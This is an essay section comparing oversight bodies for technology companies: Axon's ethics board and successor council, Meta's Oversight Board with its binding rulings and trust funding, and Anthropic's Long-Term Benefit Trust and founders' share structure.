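The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that the company stop developing the drones, citing the company's failure to seek meaningful input from the ethics board. Axon answered that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. If that estimate is close to right, the majority's caution leads to many avoidable deaths. But Axon did not share the analysis with The Markup, and the figure seems to count shootings where a drone could have been used, whether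 or not it would have worked.

By resigning, the members also lost their early view of Axon's plans, which they had valued because it let them warn lawmakers and the public. The Markup found that Axon had also removed the board's reports from its website. Resignation was the members' one real sanction, and they could not use it again if the company revived the project after they left.

They also couldn't stop other companies. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported in July 2026 that schools in three states would have drones from another maker in the coming academic year. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that remote pilots can now send out drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel at a high school in Deltona, Florida. The plan is close to the one that led Axon's board members to resign, except that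 these drones don't carry Tasers.

Axon has become a large drone business. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and to become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). The two companies are expanding a service that sends drones to emergencies as first responders.

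The board gave useful advice for four years, and its members won a delay by resigning, so it did not simply fail. But the promise to consult it failed when it mattered most, and resignation is a poor way to enforce that promise because it destroys the board. Binding rulings, which Meta has tried, are the obvious alternative. Smith argued that if the board had governing rights, Axon would have to appoint more members who favoured its police customers' view of public safety, which would defeat the board's purpose. If other executives agree with him, companies will invite their toughest critics only onto boards that the companies are free to ignore.

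### The successor council and the return to face recognition

In September 2022 Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls it an independent body of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. Its members have included two men who had been in prison and a mother who lost her son to gun violence. This membership is closer than the old board's to what the civil rights groups asked for in 2018.

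It looks weaker in other ways. An Axon executive vice president leads it, and it reviews only "a limited number" of early-stage products each year. When The Markup investigated in September 2023, Axon had not posted any of the council's reports or its operating principles, and it declined to make members available for interviews. The company also would not say directly whether the council was advising it on armed drones. Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023.

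In December 2025 Axon returned to face recognition. Around 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. The cameras did not alert the officers to matches, which trained staff reviewed later.

Smith (2025) argued in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019, and he described the trial as research rather than a product launch. He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether any members had objected.

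The old board had planned to reconsider face recognition once it was accurate and fair enough. With that board gone, Axon decided on its own to go ahead with the trial, which did not clearly meet those conditions. Axon told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make face recognition less accurate for people with darker skin. Friedman said in the same story that a pilot was "a great idea" in principle, but he wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and elected lawmakers to debate the technology first.

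Axon would not name the company that supplied the matching software. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier as Corsight AI in April 2026. Police in Essex, England, had earlier paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. A fault stopped the matching for a week in Edmonton.

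Public bodies had limited say over the trial. The city's police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial, and her office warned that she had not approved it. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her permission. They are due to report on the results before taking the project further.

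## Meta: an Oversight Board with binding rulings and company money

When Axon went against its ethics board, the members could only protest and resign. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to take down or restore a post, and it draws its budget from a trust that Meta cannot revoke. But its power covers only what people post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and the board has no say over which AI models Meta builds or releases.

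Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the Oversight Board in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook. In a letter that Facebook (2019) published, he promised that rulings would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees". He also compared the board to Facebook's board of directors, saying it would hold the company accountable to users as the directors do to shareholders. The comparison overstated the Oversight Board's power, because it cannot dismiss the chief executive as directors can.

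### From Meta's money to the board's members

Meta funds the Oversight Board Trust, which it created in October 2019. A trust company holds the money, and three to six individual trustees decide how to use it. An amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023) names six trustees, including Catherine O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School.

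The trust in turn funds the limited liability company that contracts with the members and employs the staff. The trustees automatically become the company's managers, and the board's three to five co-chairs join them as special managers. According to the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the co-chairs help to set the annual budget and to appoint or remove the executive director, so the people who decide cases have some influence over their own resources.

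Meta helped recruit the first members, but the board now finds its own. A membership committee interviews candidates, the whole board votes on them, and the trustees formally appoint those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) reported that the charter allowed for as many as 40 part-time members. The board has always had far fewer, and a report by the Oversight Board (2026) put its membership at 20 in July.

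| Role | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Individual trustees | Meta | Meta, around the end of a term or after a formal accusation of serious misconduct; a majority of the trustees, at any time |
| Managers of the company | Nobody: trustees and co-chairs hold the post automatically | They lose the post when they stop being trustees or co-chairs |
| Board members | The trustees, after a majority vote of the board | The trustees, after a two-thirds vote of the other members, and only for breaking the code of conduct |

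The rule on removing members is the best protection in the structure. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), which explains how public comments shaped the charter, gives its wording: the trustees "may not remove a member due to content decisions they have made". Meta has no vote on removal. The bylaws require approval from both the company's individual managers and the individual trustees, but these are the same people, so the double approval adds less protection than it seems to, and the real obstacle to removal is the two-thirds vote of the board.

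Meta influences the Oversight Board indirectly, through its trustees. Under the trust agreement, which the board publishes, trustees serve a first term of two years and later terms of three. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, with or without a reason, in the last six months of a term or the opening months of the next. It also picks the trustees' chair. Each trustee earns at least $200,000 a year, so one who hopes to stay has a reason to remain on good terms with the company. Trustees do not decide cases, and under the agreement they are to protect the members' independent judgment. But they control the budget, and they would have to oppose Meta if it tried to weaken the board.

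A change to the charter needs the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board's members. Meta can therefore veto changes the board wants, which has become important now that the board hopes to work for other companies.

### What the board can order and what it can only recommend

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post must first appeal to Meta itself. Lawfare explains that if that appeal fails, the user can appeal to the Oversight Board, provided their account is still active. At first, users could only ask the board to restore posts that Meta had removed. Since April 2021, they have also been able to ask it to remove posts that Meta left up. Meta can also refer cases to the board.

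A committee of board members chooses a few cases that seem important or likely to set a precedent. A panel of five considers each case and drafts a decision. The rest of the board reviews the draft before the board publishes the decision and its reasons.

The board's ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta mostly decides whether to apply the same reasoning to similar posts, and in 2019 it promised only to consider doing so. The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules or how Meta enforces them. Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion, which is general advice on a difficult question. Recommendations and advisory opinions do not bind the company, but it has to respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

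Two early disputes tested the boundary between the board's binding rulings and its advice. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and asked the board to review the decision. The board upheld the suspension but said that an open-ended penalty had no basis in Facebook's rules, and it gave the company six months to choose a proportionate one. Facebook chose two years. The company accepted a ruling against its own conduct in a case it cared about, but the board left it the hardest part of the decision.

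In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as the order was binding, but refused to suspend him. The suspension would probably have been more valuable to his opponents, since without it he could post another video.

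*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. This is close to true legally, because the trust agreement records only an intention to comply and no user can easily sue to enforce a ruling. In practice, Meta seems to have carried out the board's rulings on individual posts. But removing one video has almost no effect on Meta's business, while openly defying the board would make headlines, so this record is weak evidence that Meta would obey a binding order that hurt its business.

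### The altered video of President Biden

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of then US president Joe Biden. The original footage showed him putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's clothes and kissing her on the cheek. Someone had edited it to repeat the moment his hand touched her chest, and the caption called him a paedophile.

Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta closed the report without a human review. The user appealed, and a reviewer at Meta looked at the clip and left it up. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case and published its decision in February 2024, about nine months after the clip appeared.

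The board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up. Meta's rule on manipulated media applied only to videos that were made or altered with AI and showed people saying things they had not said. This clip was made with ordinary editing and showed Biden doing something he had not done. The alteration was also fairly obvious.

But the board thought the rule made little sense. heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* summarises the criticism that the rule focused on the technology behind a fake and neglected the effect the images could have. The board recommended that Meta cover audio as well as video, and fakes of actions as well as speech, regardless of the tool used. It also wanted Meta to label most misleading media instead of removing it.

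Meta responded in April 2024 that it would start labelling a much wider range of AI-generated video, audio and images in May, and that in July it would stop removing material solely because it broke the old rule. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* credits the board's criticism with leading to the new labels.

The binding ruling kept the post up, so it changed nothing, but the board also made recommendations that Meta was free to reject, and these changed how the company treated AI-generated content for all its users. The board often has its greatest influence through such recommendations, which, like an advisory council's, depend on good arguments, publicity and a company that is willing to listen. Binding rulings help by giving the board a steady supply of real cases and giving people a reason to pay attention to what it says about them.

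Despite the new labels, the board called on Meta in March 2026 to do more to help users recognise deceptive AI-generated content during wars. The board's May follow-up, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, described fake scenes of missile strikes and captured soldiers that had reached hundreds of millions of viewers.

In September the board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), one of a Scottish councillor and the other of a Muslim campaigner. Meta had left the councillor's video up, but the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) found that it contained hate speech against refugees. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the board attached nine recommendations to the rulings. Meta had to remove the videos, but it could again decide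 for itself what to do about its rules.

### How much advice Meta takes

By April 2026 the board had published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, according to Engadget. It receives millions of requests, so nearly everyone who appeals gets no ruling. A decision can take months, and by then most posts have already reached their audience. Critics have complained about this delay for years. The board can move faster in urgent cases, but it is better at examining Meta's rules than at handling ordinary users' appeals.

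Reports differ on how fully Meta has followed the board's recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says that the board made more than 300 between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta "implemented about 75% of them". Engadget, citing the board, reports that Meta agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of the recommendations, which is a much lower standard than implementing what the board asked for.

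Meta's own total counts responses to the Board's recommendations. Turner (2026), writing for the company in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, puts it at 326 by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this number measures whether Meta kept its promise to reply, not how often it adopted the recommendations.

Any such percentage also counts a small change the same as a large one. One of Turner's examples is that Meta gives users more specific notices when it removes a post because a government has reported it as illegal. The share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. This is a real improvement, but it probably required little of Meta. After failures around Brazil's 2022 election, the board made the more demanding request that Meta publish measures of how well it protects elections. The board was still waiting for them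 in October 2026.

The 75% figure shows that Meta routinely takes the board's advice seriously, but it can't show how often Meta has accepted advice it strongly disliked.

### What the irrevocable trust protects

Meta funded the board generously at first. According to MediaPost, it committed $130 million when the board launched in 2020 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024, Meta promised at least $30 million a year for the following three years (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, Reuters).

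In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. The two sides were negotiating, and one option was a split, after which the trust would create a new body to serve other technology platforms. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* reported that Meta would prefer not to end all funding.

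Engadget's source said that Meta had so far paid only half of the money for 2028, which was already a smaller sum than in earlier years. Meta replied that it had committed to fund the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". Both statements could be true, because a company can intend to pay and still hold the money back while it negotiates.

On 28 May 2026 the board announced that Meta had committed additional funds to secure its work through 2028. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, said Meta had also agreed to keep referring difficult cases, asking for policy advice and responding publicly to recommendations. The board did not disclose how much Meta had committed, but heise and MediaPost, both citing Reuters, put it at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. It isn't clear whether the sum includes the 2028 money that Meta had not yet paid, or whether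 the cut in 2026 had taken the budget below the promised $30 million.

If Meta dislikes a ruling, it cannot take back money already in the trust. For tax reasons, the trust agreement lets Meta swap the trust's assets for others, but the trustees must ensure that the replacements are worth as much. If the trust closes, the remaining assets go to organisations that protect free expression, chosen jointly by Meta and the trustees.

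The trust agreement does not protect money that Meta has yet to pay in. Nobody has to contribute more, except that Meta must cover the insurance premiums of the company's managers if the trust runs short. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend an increase, but Meta may ignore the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion". A promise like the one in 2024 may carry weight with the public, but the agreement does not oblige Meta to keep it.

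This funding arrangement delays Meta's financial pressure on the board by a few years. That is a considerable benefit, since Google could close its council in a week and Axon could go against its board within three. But members and staff know when the money will run out, and since 2026 they have had to judge Meta while negotiating with it over the board's survival. No one has shown that this has softened a ruling, and the board's public criticism remained sharp through the autumn. Members and staff still face a temptation to go easy on Meta, and a trust could reduce it only if Meta paid in enough capital to fund the board from the returns.

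A trust also can't make Meta refer cases or policy questions to the board. Platformer's sources said these referrals had slowed in the months before April 2026. The board still gets cases from user appeals, but Meta can withhold the questions its own executives find hardest.

### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which let users add context to one another's posts. Meta would also loosen its rules on hate speech, including protections for immigrants and LGBT people, and wait for users to report many kinds of rule-breaking posts before removing them. Zuckerberg said that earlier policies had led to "too much censorship". Many observers saw the changes as an effort to please the incoming Trump administration.

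These were the largest changes to Meta's content rules since the board's creation, and the board had no part in them. One of its co-chairs said they came as a "surprise". The board could overrule Meta on individual posts, but the charter let Meta decide when to ask for policy advice, so Meta didn't break it by changing the rules without consulting the board.

In February a coalition of more than 250 human rights advocates, fact-checkers and other groups called on the Oversight Board's members to resign together. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes their open letter, in which they said that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" and that the board had no real power. Members of Congress wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had made the board "toothless".

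The co-chairs answered that they were examining the effects of the changes and would keep issuing binding decisions, as well as recommendations to which Meta had to respond. Nobody resigned in protest, as members of Axon's board had. Meta's board members had more to lose, since leaving meant giving up their power over individual posts and their right to a public answer. A mass resignation probably would not have changed Meta's position either. Axon's plan embarrassed the company in front of almost everyone, but the new administration and many American conservatives welcomed Meta's policy, and some of them would have been glad to see the board go.

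The board instead used its pending cases. Some already concerned posts about immigrants and transgender people, so it could examine the new hate speech rules without an invitation, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* explained. In April 2025 the board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily". It asked the company to assess whether they would do more harm in some countries, especially those in crisis, than in others, and to publish results on Community Notes every six months. Meta said it would respond within 60 days. Carozza told Reuters, in The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), that all the signs pointed to Meta remaining committed to the board.

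Meta did consult the board on the next step, asking later in 2025 for an advisory opinion on what to consider when expanding Community Notes to other countries. Tech Brew reported that the board replied in March 2026 that the notes could not properly replace fact-checkers and that a worldwide launch might seriously endanger human rights. According to Tech Brew, Community Notes produced about 900 published notes in the United States in their first six months, while fact-checkers' work led to labels on roughly 35 million posts in the European Union over the same period. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one fact-check can put a label on many copies of a post, but the gap is still very large. Meta had announced the end of its American fact-checking programme more than a year before the board replied, so the advice could affect only what happened elsewhere.

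Another dispute followed in October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. Meta had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, and had restricted advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. In a statement by its co-chairs, the Oversight Board (2026) called these "recurring enforcement failures" and asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme that gives important accounts a human review before Meta acts against them. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical errors.

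Meta's explanation may well be right, and the co-chairs also described the No Kings removal as an error. They complained that Meta's systems should have caught it sooner. A later ruling cannot make up for an account's absence in the last days before a protest or a vote, and a board that takes months over a case is poorly suited to preventing that absence. The co-chairs' statement was also not a ruling, so it placed no obligation on Meta.

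### The board's attempt to work for AI companies

The board has been looking for work beyond Meta. In *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026), the co-chair set out plans to offer guidance to the whole industry and to press for safeguards in the design of large language models. Some members have publicly proposed similar oversight for AI companies. According to Engadget, a few of those companies have privately said they would be open to working with the board, but none has said so publicly.

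The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement, set up a new company or move money to another trust. The board began talks with Meta in the autumn of 2025 about changing its legal documents, and Engadget reported in April 2026 that Meta had so far declined to move forward. The trust's stated purpose already extends to decisions about content on "one or more online platforms", so it seems broad enough for another social network, though a chatbot is a less obvious fit.

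Meta has given such consent before. It allowed the trust to fund a separate organisation that settles disputes over content moderation in Europe. It also used to encourage the idea that the board might serve other platforms, and as recently as March 2026 Turner described the board as increasingly well placed to be "an industry-wide resource". AI companies are a more awkward case because Meta competes with them directly. For years, board members have received confidential briefings on how Meta's systems work, and Meta could reasonably ask how they would keep that information from influencing their advice to a rival.

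Still, Platformer reported that Meta has long urged the board to find other sources of money, yet the board can't take on the most likely new clients unless Meta agrees. A board spokesperson told Engadget that it was having "meaningful discussions" with Meta about its future, that neither side had made a decision, and that its daily work was unchanged. The May funding announcement did not resolve the question. Carozza wrote only that the board would share its lessons with AI developers, which it can do without changing any legal document.

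In July 2026 the Oversight Board published research on whether leading AI models restrict free expression. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) describes the work as part of an effort to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. The developers other than Meta have signed no agreement with the board, so they don't have to respond to its findings or follow them.

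## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The Trust can't overrule management's decisions itself. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can overrule Meta about a post but has no say in who runs the company.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set up the trust in 2023. For three years, outsiders knew about it mostly from short descriptions by the company and its lawyers. The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its shares began trading in November, described the trust in much more detail. It also showed how much power the founders were keeping.

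### From one director to a majority

At the end of a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. It has no economic rights, so it pays no dividends and would earn nothing if someone bought the company.

The trust's share of the board grew in steps. Under the original plan that Morley and colleagues described, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or on milestones such as Anthropic raising a certain amount of money, so the company could see how the trust behaved before giving it a majority.

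The board now has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director before the share sale. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes the arrangement in the filing.

| Who elects the seats | Directors in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The trust (four seats) | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one seat empty |
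| The founders, after the share sale (three seats) | Dario Amodei, chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board; Yasmin Razavi, partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |

The empty seat had belonged to Jay Kreps, a technology executive who resigned in May 2026. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most. By late October, the trust's choices held three of the six occupied seats. According to the filing, Class T directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" board, which is true even when one of their seats is empty.

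Anthropic's directors owe their fiduciary duty to the company, which is a public benefit corporation, and do not take orders from the trust. Trustees who think a new model is too dangerous can choose directors who are likely to agree, but those directors still have to decide for themselves.

### What the trust cannot do

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can't stop the release of a model, order more safety tests or dismiss an executive. Class T stock also carries no vote on general shareholder matters.

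The trust can block important decisions only indirectly, though some coverage makes it sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block such decisions. Under the certificate that loops examined, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trustees could then try to stop the transfer through the directors they had elected. This rule seems meant for a sale of the company or its technology, and a product launch might not trigger it.

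The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI and its effects on society. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That description is generous, since the trust can only choose directors and give advice.

Two of the trust's directors, Liddell and Narasimhan, are much closer to these decisions. They make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. If the trust ever affects a particular release, it will probably be because one of them asks hard questions about that release.

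### The trustees

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Bernanke, who joined in July; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They cannot own shares in Anthropic directly, but they can presumably still own an index fund that includes the company.

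Trustees barred from owning shares may still be attracted by the prospect of a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but other trustees now know that they could go on to work for the leaders they oversee.

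The filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, but he left in 2024 for a government job. None of the current four made their career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

He has a point, though it may matter less than it seems. Trustees choose directors, and a former central banker may judge character and institutional pressure at least as well as a machine learning researcher. The gap would be more serious in an emergency, when the trustees would have to decide whether technical evidence about a model justified opposing management. They would need advice from people who did not work for management.

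### The founders' share

Before the share sale, the founders' influence came from their jobs, their ordinary shares and their reputation among employees. The October filing added Class F, a single share that seven of the co-founders hold through a company of their own. It gives them 50.1% of the votes on nearly all shareholder matters, so they control the election of every director the trust does not choose.

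The 50.1% stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Together, the trust and the founders elect the whole board.

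The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) notes that the filing leaves out Mann, whom the company still considers a co-founder. If no majority of the seven agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

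After that, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. For now, the founders have three board seats, the top two jobs and a majority of the general vote.

They can also contest one of the trust's seats. According to 凤凰网, one of the four Class T directors is a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote on the matter. The company has also created Class E stock, which gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few matters.

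If the designated director sided with the founders' three directors, they would have a majority of four of the seven votes, and the trust could not replace that director over the committee's objection unless employees agreed. This may be part of what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq, the stock exchange where Anthropic trades, normally requires independent directors in that role but exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so a founder can serve on the committee.

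### Who can change the rules

Class T stock gives the trust its power in the company, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most amendments to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board of directors or the other shareholders. A failsafe also lets a supermajority of shareholders make changes alone. It was to become harder to use as the trust gained board seats, because the stakes would be higher and the company would have less need to experiment.

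The certificate in force shortly before the share sale had no such override. In loops's reading, it allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of stock. He inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can elect.

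On 22 October, Bilanz still reported that the terms governing the trust were undisclosed. Four days later, the filing made many of them public, including the powers of Class T and the role of the founders' share. But the filing only summarizes the agreement for investors, and a single definition or exception in the full text could decide a dispute. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has now published that text.

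The filing also covers what happens if the trust's share no longer exists or belongs to someone outside the trust. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is sensible for a company that may outlive its founders, though it could also help someone who wanted to weaken the trust.

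### How the trust could replace a chief executive

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive insists on releasing a model that its safety researchers consider dangerous, and the trustees want him removed. Nobody has tried this, so the times below are rough guesses.

| Step | Who could block or delay it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn about the risk and decide to act | Managers who withhold information; the trustees themselves, if they disagree | Days or weeks |
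| They urge their directors to stop the release | The directors, who may reach a different view | Days |
| The trust fills its empty seat or replaces a director who disagrees | Candidates who refuse; for the designated seat, the nominating committee and then employees | Weeks or months |
| The board dismisses the chief executive | Directors who support him | A day, once there are enough votes |
| The new leadership stays in place | Employees, investors and founders who want him back | Days or weeks |

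The trustees might not hear about the problem in time. They can request information, but a product launch may not count as one of the events that Anthropic must report to them in advance. The four trustees in office could also split two against two.

If they did agree, their best first step would be to ask the board of directors to delay the release. The board has the authority to delay it without dismissing anyone, and a chief executive might give way when he saw he was about to lose the vote. He would become the obstacle only if he refused to obey or seemed likely to try again.

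With the board as it stood in October, a vote to dismiss the chief executive could tie three to three. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, so a tie would leave him in his job. Loops found that the certificate then in force let him break ties except when he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job. If he left the meeting, the trust's three directors could outvote the remaining two.

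The trust could get a safer majority by filling its empty seat. As the only holder of Class T, it does not need to persuade other shareholders. The vote could take minutes, but finding a suitable person takes much longer. Kreps's seat was still empty more than five months after he left, although the trust had no known dispute with management. Trustees who wanted to be ready for a crisis would keep every seat filled and have a few candidates in mind.

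A director elected by the trust might also disagree with it. If Hastings, for example, thought the model was safe enough, the trust could replace him, unless he held the designated seat, in which case the nominating committee could ask employees to decide. The committee can do this only if the trust removes the director without cause, but disagreement about a release would hardly count as cause. A vote would also reveal the dispute to employees, many of whom like the chief executive and own shares in the company.

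Even after a successful vote, the former chief executive could remain on the board, because the founders' share elects his seat. He and his allies could campaign for his return. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back in four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's trust could resist such pressure for longer, because investors can't easily remove its trustees, but it could not make employees stay.

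At best, the trustees could stop a release in about a week. If they first had to change the board, it could take months, while the company could put the model on sale in a day. The power to replace directors is much better suited to restraining a chief executive who takes too many risks over several years than to stopping one bad decision.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Well before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic was asking for credit for this safeguard while keeping secret the terms that would show how well it worked.

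The criticism that the trust was secretive was fair for most of its existence, and the filing only partly answers it. Loops thought Anthropic should have published both agreements immediately instead of waiting for the share sale. Publication has no obvious downside for the company. Investors would want to know exactly how control of the company might change, and other developers could copy the arrangement if it is good.

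Impatient investors are now less of a threat to the trust, and the founders, whom it is meant to check, are more of one. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. If an amendment to the trust needs a large majority of all the votes, ordinary investors can't reach it without the founders' 50.1%. The trust is therefore weakest in a dispute with the founders, who can help to override it.

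A trustee who faces re-election every year could hesitate to dissent, but the other trustees, not the chief executive, vote on re-election. The greater danger is that four or five people who choose one another, in consultation with the company, will gradually pick colleagues whom management finds easy to work with, and longer terms would not prevent this.

Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment. It defends the override by arguing that nobody can write perfect rules for an institution without precedent, and that a mistake nobody could correct might be worse than a power shareholders could abuse. It also defends the founders' power, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing, which KSL quotes. A company that fears commercial pressure can reasonably want its owners to be stewards of its mission, but the founders also run the business, and the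 trust exists partly in case their judgment fails.

There is no public example of the trust opposing management. Its known decisions are appointments, which the company announced and praised. The trustees may have persuaded management in private, or had no serious reason to object. But a powerless trust would have the same public record, so we can't tell from the appointments which explanation is right.

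### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic changed one of its most important safety commitments in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for increasingly dangerous models, had committed it to pause training or hold back a model if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to do this on its own. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers kept going.

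The October filing takes a similar position. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also finds that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The trust had a limited formal role in the February decision. Under the earlier policy, the board of directors had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trustees had no veto. The directors elected by the trust also lacked a majority at the time, since Narasimhan had not yet joined and they held at most half of the occupied seats.

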